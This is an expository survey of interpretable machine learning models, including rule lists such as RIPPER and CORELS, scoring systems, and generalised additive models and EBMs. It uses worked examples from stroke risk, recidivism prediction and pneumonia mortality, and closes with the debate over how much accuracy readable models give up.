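Krishnan and Hougen's *SR4-Fit* (2026) extracts rules in the same way as RuleFit but changes how the penalty selects them, because RuleFit's results varied noticeably between runs. When used to predict which party would win seats in the US House of Representatives, the method was 99.9% accurate on the smallest set of features, against 99.7% for RuleFit. The features included the shares of registered Democrats and Republicans in each district, and every method tested did very well.

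A scoring system gives each feature a small whole number of points, which a person can add up without a calculator. Doctors use CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. Its designers chose the points by hand. Ustun and Rudin's SLIM (2016) instead learns the points from data, searching for whole numbers that minimise mistakes plus a penalty for each feature used. Their later RiskSLIM chooses points whose totals correspond to probabilities, and FasterRisk (2022) produces similar scores more quickly.

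Points for single symptoms can't reproduce the sickness score because they can only be added together. If fever and cough are worth 5 points each, a patient with both gets 10. A scoring system can include a separate item for a combination of symptoms, but someone has to propose it.

### RIPPER: growing and pruning one rule at a time

Cohen's RIPPER (1995) is a greedy rule learner. With two classes, it learns rules for the rarer one and predicts the other by default. If 18 of 90 patients have flu, for example, it learns rules that identify flu. It grows a rule on two thirds of the patients and prunes it on the rest.

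The growing set has 60 patients, 12 of them ill. RIPPER starts with a rule that covers everyone and adds the condition with the largest gain:

gain = *p*₁ × [log₂(*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *n*₁)) − log₂(*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *n*₀))]

Here *p* and *n* are the numbers of ill and healthy patients that the rule covers, before (0) and after (1) the addition. If "fever" covers 10 ill and 10 healthy patients, its gain is 10 × (−1 + 2.32) = 13.2. If "recent travel" covers 3 ill patients and no healthy ones, its group is purer, but its gain is only 3 × 2.32 = 7.0. RIPPER therefore picks fever. Adding "cough" then leaves 8 ill patients and 1 healthy one. Adding "under 60" leaves 5 ill and none healthy, so RIPPER stops growing the rule.

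The last condition may fit only a quirk of those 60 patients, so RIPPER tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule and computes (*p* − *n*) / (*p* + *n*) for each version on the 30 patients it set aside. Suppose the full rule covers 2 ill patients and 1 healthy one there, which gives 0.33. Without "under 60", it covers 5 ill patients and 1 healthy one, which gives 0.67. Without "cough" as well, it covers 6 of each, which gives 0. RIPPER keeps "fever and cough" because that version has the highest value.

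It then removes every patient the rule covers and starts again on the others. It stops when a new rule is wrong too often, or when the rules become too long for the number of mistakes they prevent. Finally, it tests whether a new or extended version of each rule would do better.

RIPPER has the same weakness as a greedy tree. Suppose the target is a sickness score of exactly 5, which two of the four possible patients have. Adding the condition "fever" to an empty rule leaves two patients, one of whom has that score. The proportion is still half, so the gain is zero. The same is true of "cough", "no fever" and "no cough".

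### CORELS: proving that a list is the best

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, avoid this problem by searching over whole lists. Their algorithm, CORELS, minimises

*R* = share of training cases misclassified + λ*K*

where *K* is the number of rules, leaving out the final "else". Hu and colleagues later used the same objective for trees, with leaves in place of rules.

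CORELS starts from candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", that another program has extracted from the data. 122 candidates can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four. CORELS builds lists from the top down and narrows the search by branch and bound, like Hu and colleagues' algorithm. Its lower bound on *R* is the mistakes of the rules chosen so far plus λ*K*, because adding rules later can't change the prediction for a case that an earlier rule has captured.

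CORELS also uses several other bounds to narrow its search. Like a split in an optimal tree, every rule in an optimal list must capture a minimum share of the cases, here λ. Any list must make some mistakes on cases with identical features but different outcomes. The largest reduction in the search comes from the order of the rules. "Male and aged 18 to 20" followed by "more than three prior offences" captures the same people as the reverse order, so the same people remain for later rules. CORELS only has to extend whichever order makes fewer mistakes. For four rules, this removes up to 23 of the 24 orders, and Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of realistic size without it.

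When no partial lists remain, CORELS has either evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. Most of the running time goes into this proof. On data about police searches in New York, with λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in less than a hundredth of a second and needed 70 seconds to finish. With λ = 0.0025, which allows longer lists, it found the best one in 56 seconds and finished in about 27 minutes. The proof applies only to accuracy on the training data and to lists made from the candidate conditions.

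Goel and colleagues reduced a regression with 7,705 variables to a scoring system with three items that an officer could add up before deciding whether to search someone for a weapon: 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights and sounds of criminal activity. On a larger set of New York data, CORELS's lists found at least 40% of the weapons while searching well under 25% of the people. With a threshold of one point, the scoring system found about as many weapons as the best list but required searching more than 30% of the people. With any higher threshold, it found fewer than 25% of the weapons.

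### Bayesian rule lists and the risk of stroke

CORELS returns a single list of rules that gives yes/no predictions. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) had earlier assigned probabilities to the possible lists. The user states in advance roughly how many rules the list should have and how many conditions each rule should contain. Lists close to that size get a higher prior probability, and the method then raises or lowers each list's probability according to how well it separates the outcomes in the data.

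There are far too many lists to compute the probability of each, so the algorithm samples them. It starts with a random list and repeatedly proposes adding, removing or moving a rule, accepting changes so that more probable lists turn up more often. Each rule then predicts a risk. If a rule captures 100 patients and 23 of them had a stroke, the estimated risk is (23 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 23.5%.

Letham and colleagues applied this to 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The algorithm could use age, sex and 4,146 medications and medical conditions. One of the resulting lists was:

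```
if hemiplegia and age over 60                → 58.9%
else if cerebrovascular disorder             → 47.8%
else if transient ischaemic attack           → 23.8%
else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery,
        without infarction                   → 15.8%
else if altered consciousness and age over 60 → 16.0%
else if age 70 or under                      → 4.6%
else                                         → 8.7%
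```

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often after a severe stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The table shows each method's AUC, which is the chance that the method ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | 0.756 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, an extension of CHADS₂ | 0.677 |
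| CART | 0.704 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Average over all sampled rule lists | 0.775 |

The single list clearly beat the doctors' scores and CART, and came fairly close to the random forest. An average over thousands of lists matched the random forest, but it is too large for anyone to read. The comparison with CHADS₂ somewhat favours the rule list, because the list was trained on other patients in the same database, while CHADS₂ was fixed years earlier using 1,733 patients from a different database.

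In a second test, on final positions in tic-tac-toe, the algorithm found the eight ways for X to win and was 100% accurate, compared with 90% for CART. Letham and colleagues had set the algorithm to favour lists of about eight rules with three conditions each, which matches the form of the correct answer.

### Predicting re-arrest

CORELS is best known for a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Northpointe (now Equivant), which makes COMPAS, computes the score from 137 variables and keeps the details secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disputed this.

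Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 6,907 people to predict who would face a new charge within two years. A typical list from CORELS was:

```
if age 18–20 and male                 → yes
else if age 21–22 and 2–3 prior offences → yes
else if more than 3 prior offences     → yes
else                                   → no
```

On people left out of training, such lists were 66.5% accurate on average and COMPAS was 66.0% accurate. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so this difference is too small to favour either. Random forests and seven other learning algorithms did no better. These accuracies are all modest, since predicting "no" for everyone would be about 54% accurate. An even simpler list that used only age and prior offences performed about as well.

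CORELS had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from Broward County's own outcomes, which Northpointe did not have when it produced the scores. COMPAS also grades people from 1 to 10, but Angelino and colleagues counted every score of 5 or more as a "yes". Their accuracy figure therefore ignores the difference between a 5 and a 10, which a court might treat quite differently. The other learning algorithms received the same coarse yes/no features as CORELS, so their results don't show whether they could have made better use of detailed records. Even so, COMPAS used over a hundred extra questions with no visible gain in accuracy, which counts against it.

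Like COMPAS, the short lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues attribute this disparity to age and criminal history, since Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 recorded crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. They claim only that people can debate a list's fairness more easily when they can see the list, not that their own lists are fair. Anyone can object, for instance, that the first rule predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. New charges also depend on whom the police arrest, so neither method was predicting crime itself.

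Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that secrecy also undermined the debate about bias. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score falls in a straight line with age, but when Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores, the lowest score at each age followed a bent line. ProPublica's analysis had assumed a straight one. After subtracting their own estimate of the effect of age, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They could not confirm the estimate, because only Northpointe has the formula. Rudin co-invented CORELS, so this is not an independent view of the comparison. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) raises the more practical problem that defendants can't easily check whether their secret scores rest on correct inputs.

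### Where rules become hard to read

Each line of a rule list is easy to read, but as Krishnamoorthy (2026) points out in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. In the stroke list, "age 70 or under → 4.6%" covers only people who match none of the rules above it. A 65-year-old with a cerebrovascular disorder gets a risk of 47.8% from the second line. A 55-year-old with hemiplegia but none of the other diagnoses gets 4.6%, because the first rule requires an age over 60. A doctor might well question that prediction, as doctors questioned a learned rule that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients, but would first have to trace the case through six lines.

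The sickness list has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its last line is "else → 5", and the actual reason, that the patient has exactly one symptom, appears nowhere. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved in 2023 that finding a minimal set of features that guarantees a decision list's prediction is NP-hard. The task is easy for three lines, but people can't be expected to do it in their heads for long lists.

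Rule sets avoid the hidden negations of rule lists, but their rules can contradict one another. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls this negative overlap, which occurs when some possible input satisfies two rules with different predictions. If a patient satisfies both "fever → ill" and "vaccinated → healthy", neither rule by itself explains the prediction, which also depends on how the system breaks the tie.

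Siala and colleagues checked rule sets from two widely used programs. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped in Orange's rule sets, and about 99% in Boomer's. Boomer adds up the votes of its rules, so it produces overlap by design. Two rules also count as overlapping if any logically possible input satisfies both, even if that input never occurs, so two short rules about different features will nearly always overlap. Even so, a reader of these rule sets can't take a single rule as the reason for a prediction. The same conflicts also occurred, though much less often, among Anchors, rules that explain individual predictions of a black box.

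Conditions can also be redundant, like the second one in "temperature above 39 and temperature above 38". Redundancy is harder to spot when it depends on other rules, as with the "no fever" condition in the clinic's fever-first tree. Siala and colleagues found very few redundant conditions in rule sets, but many in decision trees when they treated each path as a rule. In greedily grown classification trees, about a third of the conditions were redundant because of other paths, compared with a tenth in optimal trees.

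They also prove that if a rule set has no negative overlap and no redundant conditions, and each condition fixes the value of a feature, the rule that applies to a case is a minimal sufficient reason for its prediction, so it can be taken at face value. Developers can check for these properties before they call a rule set interpretable.

Rules overlap most in weighted ensembles. Krishnamoorthy notes that 10 to 20 RuleFit rules may apply to one case, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. Even in the three-rule version of the sickness score, a patient with both symptoms triggers all three rules, with weights of +5, +5 and −8. Krishnamoorthy's alternative allows each original variable to appear in only one small tree, so different trees can't give the same variable conflicting effects. On twelve medical datasets, this method required a reader to inspect 9 to 87 times fewer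 conditions than XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting.

### Learning rules with a pretrained model

All of these algorithms learn from scratch on each dataset. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trained a neural network once, on randomly generated logical formulas, to write rules for new datasets. The network, called the Neural Rule Inducer, receives statistics about each condition, such as how often it holds among positive and negative cases. Because it doesn't use the names of the features, it can be applied to data on patients or mushrooms without retraining. It outputs up to eight rules and predicts "yes" if a case satisfies any of them.

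Phua tested the network on 14 public datasets, giving every method only a fifth of the data to learn from. The network's mean accuracy was 69.7%, against 75.5% for RIPPER and 82.7% for a generalised additive model, both trained on each dataset separately. It did best relative to the other methods on a diabetes dataset, where its rule "glucose above the median and age above the median" was 68.0% accurate, slightly ahead of all eight. On a dataset of car evaluations its accuracy was 51.2%, against 90.3% for RIPPER.

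In a further test, Phua generated data from known rules and checked whether the rules the network learned were logically equivalent to them. They were equivalent in 99.5% of cases when the known rule was a single condition, but in only 24.0% when there were four known rules of three conditions each. The network's predictions were often accurate even when its rules were wrong, so a reader could not rely on the rules to show how the data had arisen.

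The network was clearly more accurate than RIPPER when the training data contained many errors. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the network's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.4%, whereas RIPPER's fell from 98.4% to 70.3%. The network also produces its rules in about a hundredth of a second. On small datasets this saves little time, because conventional rule learners are already fast, and for now they usually find more accurate rules.

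## Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values of the curves. The curve for age may be flat up to 50 and then rise, for example, and a reader can see from the plot how many points any age contributes. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced the class, which has the form

g(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

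Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome for a case with features *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a curve called a shape function. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so its positive values raise a prediction and its negative values lower it.

The function g is the link function. When the outcome is a number such as a price, g usually changes nothing, and the sum is the prediction. A probability needs a different link, because a sum of curves can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The usual choice is the log-odds, g(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value. A probability of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, and one of 50% has log-odds of 0. The model adds up the curves on this scale and converts the total back with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−total). Adding 1 to the total always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. It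 raises one patient's probability from 10% to 23% and another's from 50% to 73%.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. If it adds half a point to the risk score between the ages of 60 and 70, it must add the same between 20 and 30. A GAM can learn that age hardly matters until 50. In both models, though, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the other features.

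### Backfitting

With a single feature, such as age, a statistician can estimate the curve by smoothing. For each age, they fit a straight line to the data from patients of similar age and take the line's value at that age. This method fails with ten features, because hardly any two patients are similar in all ten. Hastie and Tibshirani chose an additive model mainly because each of its curves can be estimated from patients who are similar in just one feature.

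The curves still depend on one another, because older patients may do worse on account of their age or of their blood pressure. Hastie and Tibshirani estimated them with backfitting, an algorithm they credit to Friedman and Stuetzle (1981):

1. Set *b* to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature, and subtract *b* and all the other curves from each outcome.
3. Smooth what remains against that feature, and replace its curve with the result.
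4. Do the same for every other feature, then go round again until the error stops falling.

For the sickness score, *b* is 3 if the four kinds of patient are equally common. Patients without fever average 2.5 and those with fever average 3.5, so the curve for fever is −0.5 for the first group and +0.5 for the second. The curve for cough is the same, and a second round changes nothing.

| Patient | True score | Best additive fit | Error left over |
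|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 | −2 |
| Fever only | 5 | 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 | +2 |
| Cough only | 5 | 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 | +2 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 | −2 |

This is a poor model. It predicts 4 for the patient with both symptoms, twice the true score, and lowers the total squared error only from 18 to 16. The two curves are easy to read, but they don't show that fever and cough interact.

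Backfitting needs more rounds when features occur together. Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither and 10% have each symptom alone. The average score is now 1.8. In the first round fever gets ±0.8, because most patients with fever also cough, so the fever curve includes part of the effect of coughing. Cough then gets only ±0.32. In the second round fever drops to ±0.61 and cough rises to ±0.44, and further rounds bring both to ±0.5.

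Yes/no outcomes require an outer loop, which Hastie and Tibshirani named local scoring. A patient who died has an outcome of 1, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite, so the algorithm can't smooth them directly. Instead, it replaces each outcome *y* with the current log-odds plus (*y* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the current prediction. It fits the curves to these values by backfitting, with more weight on cases where *p* is near 50%, then updates *p* and repeats.

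Hastie and Tibshirani used a generalised additive model to predict which of 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer in Chicago would survive for five years. Logistic regression explained 7% of the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits, and the additive model explained 13%. Other statisticians had already worked out a formula by hand, with a cubic term for age and a logarithm for the number of affected lymph nodes. That formula explained 15%, and the curves the additive model fitted automatically were very similar in shape to the ones in the formula.

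### Tiny trees, one feature at a time

The modern version builds its curves from trees. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared ways of fitting GAMs and got the best results from gradient boosting with very small trees. Like backfitting, their algorithm cycles through the features. At each step it computes the current errors of the whole model, fits trees with two to four leaves to those errors using one feature only, and adds the result to that feature's existing curve. Backfitting replaces the curve instead.

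The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but unlike a random forest, it stays readable. Each tree for age is a step function of age, and their sum is also a step function, which fits on one plot. At every step, Lou and colleagues averaged 100 trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, to reduce noise. Errors were about 5% lower on average than with the smooth curves of earlier GAMs, though random forests, which can use interactions, did better still.

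In 2019 Nori and colleagues released this kind of model as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) in the open-source library InterpretML. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page, each curve works as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up the patient's value for each feature, adds the entries and applies the link function. Sorting the entries by size gives an exact local explanation. EBMs are still used, for example in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which applies them to running wind farms.

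An EBM also has a very low learning rate, so it adds only a small fraction of each correction. Suppose every patient has either both symptoms or neither, so that the only scores are 0 and 2. With full corrections, the model would assign the whole effect of ±1 to whichever symptom came first and nothing to the other. At a learning rate of 0.04, it assigns ±0.51 to fever and ±0.49 to cough, so the order of the features hardly matters.

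### Pair terms

In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added terms to the model for selected pairs of features, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), and called the result a GA²M. A reader can view each pair term as a heat map, with one feature along each side and colour showing the number of points the term contributes.

Adding one pair term to the sickness score cancels all the errors in the table. The term adds 2 for patients with exactly one symptom and subtracts 2 for the others. The patient with both symptoms now gets 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2.

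With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and with 1,000 features almost half a million. Fitting a full term for each would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick ranking method, FAST. They first fit all the single-feature curves and compute the remaining errors. For each pair, FAST then makes one cut in each feature, which divides the cases into four groups, and uses each group's average error as the prediction for its cases. It tries every possible pair of cuts and ranks the feature pairs by how much squared error their best cuts remove. In the sickness score, the four groups are the four kinds of patient, and the squared error drops from 16 to 0.

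The algorithm then fits the highest-ranked pairs to the errors while holding the single-feature curves fixed. The curves have already removed everything that one feature can explain alone, so a greedy tree would struggle to choose its first split, as with the sickness score. Lou and colleagues therefore choose the cuts in both features jointly.

They tested FAST on artificial data with ten features, 11 truly interacting pairs and 10,000 cases. It ranked ten of the 11 above every false pair in about ten seconds. Grove, another method, ranked all 11 correctly but took almost a week. FAST needs plenty of data when there are many features. With 100, it took a million cases to produce a reasonably good ranking. It can also pick false pairs when features are correlated. In a further experiment, though, the weight of one such pair shrank quickly once the model was fitting it alongside the true ones.

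### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for these models comes from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The project used several kinds of model to predict each patient's risk of death, so that those at low risk could stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

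A rule learner in the same project found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

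The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they had no way to find similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had also linked asthma to lower risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

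Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to one of its datasets two decades later. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a GA²M on 9,847 of the dataset's 14,199 patients and tested it on the rest. About 11% of all the patients had died. The model had 46 curves and ten pair terms. The table gives its AUC on new patients and results from a second study, on hospital readmissions.

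| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM without pair terms | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences for pneumonia are small, but here the readable models were no less accurate than the unreadable ones. Most of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of the curves. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided age and the other continuous features into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA²M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

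The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which revealed that the data contained no patients in that range, because the hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as 0. One of the heat maps showed that risk rises with age in patients without cancer but falls with age in those who have it, probably because childhood cancers differ from those of later life.

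A doctor can repair the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero, so removing one leaves the other contributions centred on the baseline. The data can't show the right value because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The repaired model is safer, but it would probably look slightly less accurate in a test on the same data, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care.

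Editing a feature's curve after training has a different effect from leaving the feature out of training. In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained EBMs on records of 158,629 births to predict complications of pregnancy. Race was the second most important feature for predicting stillbirth. If developers omit race, correlated features can take over its effect during training. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest training with race included, then flattening its curve before anyone uses the model. This makes the other curves less likely to act as substitutes for race, though it does not guarantee equal treatment.

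### Readmissions and the number of curves

In their second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012, with 3,956 features each, and tested on 100,823 patients from 2013. The GA²M matched boosted trees almost exactly, but its 4,456 terms produced more plots than anyone would read.

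Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by their contribution to an individual patient's predicted risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, compared with an average of 9%. The four largest contributions came from the patient's numbers of previous hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, ten in the past six months and four in the past three months. A second patient, also at about 93%, had received large doses of chemotherapy drugs and of the medicines given with them, which suggested an aggressive cancer.

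These short lists are exact but far from complete. The first patient's log-odds were about 5 points above average, and the six largest terms accounted for only 1.5 of those points. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is still a lot to check during a consultation.

The problem also arises with much smaller datasets. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell fitted an EBM with default settings to data on 5,822 insurance customers to predict who would buy caravan insurance. The model did as well as the winning entry in a competition on the same data, with 121 buyers among its top 800 candidates. But it had 85 curves and 77 heat maps, which would take almost three hours to read at a minute each. An EBM works through all the features in turn and gives each one a curve, even if the feature is useless,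 whereas ordinary gradient boosting can ignore useless features.

Using fewer features has its own risks. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many algorithms for training GAMs in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* and found that GAMs relying on only a few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups of people unfairly. They judged tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy overall.

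### When features can trade effects

Chang and colleagues also found that equally accurate GAMs can have different or even contradictory curves. Hastie and Tibshirani had warned in 1986 that when features depend on one another, several sets of curves can produce the same predictions.

The population in which every patient has both symptoms or neither is an extreme case. The average score is 1, and all of these models fit perfectly:

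| Curve for fever | Curve for cough | Prediction for a new patient with fever only |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0 | 2 |
| ±0.5 | ±0.5 | 1 |
| ±3 | ∓2 (cough lowers the score) | 6 |

An EBM would learn something close to the second model, because its small steps split the effect evenly, but nothing in the data makes that model preferable. In the readmission study, the counts of hospital stays over three, six and twelve months overlap in the same way, so the size of each contribution is hard to interpret without the others.

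Statisticians call this concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines it as occurring when some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others, *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ). It extends the problem of correlated features in linear regression to curved relationships. Siems and colleagues, in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), penalise correlation between the values of different curves during training. This narrows the choice of models but can reduce accuracy, so the developer has to decide how strong to make the penalty.

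Correlation between features is also one reason not to read a curve as cause and effect. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of features correlated with it. In their pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, an unmeasured variable, or chance.

### Separating main effects from interactions

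Pair terms make the curves ambiguous even when the features are independent, because a model can move part of an effect from a curve into a pair term without changing any prediction. All three of these formulas give the sickness score:

```
5 × [fever] + 5 × [cough] − 8 × [both]
8 − 3 × [fever] − 3 × [cough] − 8 × [neither]
3 ± 0.5 (fever) ± 0.5 (cough) ± 2 (pair)
```

Someone who looked only at the single-feature terms would conclude that fever adds five points, subtracts three or adds one, depending on the formula. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a convention for choosing among such formulas. A pair term may contain only what no smaller set of features can represent, and everything else moves into the single-feature curves or the constant. For the sickness score, this selects the third formula, in which the pair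 term averages zero across patients with fever, across those without it, and likewise for cough. The paper also gives a fast, exact algorithm that converts any tree-based model to this form. Applying it to trained GA²Ms changed some effects greatly, and some of the original terms contradicted the converted ones.

The converted terms still depend on the population, even though the score function stays the same. If 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only the first and 10% have only the second, the constant drops from 3 to 1.8 and the pair term for a patient with both symptoms shrinks from −2 to −0.8.

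### Confidence intervals for the curves

Someone reading a curve may also want to know which of its bumps are real. The usual way to check this for an EBM is to train the whole model many times on random subsets of the data and plot how much the curves vary. Caruana and colleagues call the plotted ranges "pseudo-errorbars". The method takes a lot of computation and has little theory behind it.

In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive proper confidence intervals by averaging the trees instead of summing them. After *B* rounds, a feature's curve is the average of its *B* trees, each multiplied by a learning rate λ. This average converges as the number of trees grows, which makes it possible to work out its statistical behaviour.

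Averaging also shrinks the curves. If the true effect is *f* and the current curve is *c*, each new tree estimates the remaining error, *f* − *c*. The average stops changing when *c* = λ(*f* − *c*), which gives *c* = *f* × λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the curve settles at half the true effect, so the algorithm doubles it at the end.

The intervals take little computation because a curve has at most a few hundred steps, however many cases there are. Fang and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error shrinks as fast as any method can achieve for this type of problem, falling to about a quarter with eight times as many cases. The proofs assume that the outcome is a sum of single-feature curves plus random noise, and that the positions of a tree's splits are independent of the values in its leaves. They therefore don't cover data like the sickness score, where a single-feature curve is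 the wrong model.

### Several curves per feature

Pair terms can handle such data, but they make the model harder to read. A contribution of −2 from fever and cough together can't be attributed to either symptom alone, and the effect of a feature that appears in several pairs is spread over several plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes an alternative, the conditionally additive local model (CALM), in which a feature may have more than one curve and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies. For the sickness score, fever would have one curve that rises by five points for patients without a cough and another that falls by three points for patients with a cough.

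To find the conditions, the algorithm first trains a black box, such as a set of boosted trees. For each feature that seems to interact strongly with others, it then grows a small tree on the other features, choosing splits that make the feature's effect in the black box as uniform as possible within each group. It discards redundant trees, because splitting fever's curve by cough makes it unnecessary to split cough's curve by fever. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data by boosting.

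A GAM fitted to bicycle rental records has a single curve for the hour of the day, so it blurs the difference between working days, when rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes, and other days, when they peak around midday. A GA²M captures this difference with one curve and seven heat maps involving the hour. A CALM with two curves for the hour, one for each kind of day, closed 83% of the gap in error between the GAM and the GA²M. Across 24 datasets, CALMs needed about eight more curves than a GAM on average.

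Even here, one plot may not show a feature's whole effect. The bicycle model has different temperature curves for day and night, so changing the hour from day to night also switches the temperature curve. The hour plot marks this switch with a dotted line and uses an arrow to show the direction of the jump, but the size of the jump depends on the temperature.

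## How much accuracy readable models give up

On the pneumonia data, a model that doctors could read predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest did. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such results are typical.

### The dispute

Leo Breiman, who co-wrote CART and later invented random forests, put accuracy first. His paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) describes two approaches to data. Statisticians in the first culture, by far the larger, assume that a simple formula plus random noise generated the data, and they interpret the formula's coefficients. The second culture treats the process behind the data as unknown and looks for whatever function best predicts new cases. Breiman thought the first culture often drew conclusions about nature from models that fitted it badly. He considered an accurate black box a better source of information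 because researchers could probe it afterwards, for example by scrambling one feature and measuring how much worse the predictions became. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin disputed that readable models are much less accurate. When the features are meaningful and well prepared, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can spot errors in the data and correct them before training the next one. Rudin also argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always agreed with the black box could replace it. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes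 decisions if a readable model performs as well.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, goes further and calls the trade-off a "persistent misconception". The dissertation develops methods for finding optimal small models that predict numbers, survival times or several outcomes at once, and reports that such models can match or beat black boxes.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton pointed out that a linear model with thousands of weights, or a very deep tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. A linear model may also need elaborate engineered features to match a network's accuracy, and then its weights apply to quantities that mean little to the reader. Generalised additive models can also be too large to read easily. Krishnamoorthy trained an EBM on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and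 counted over 12,000 conditions that a reviewer would have to read to check the whole model.

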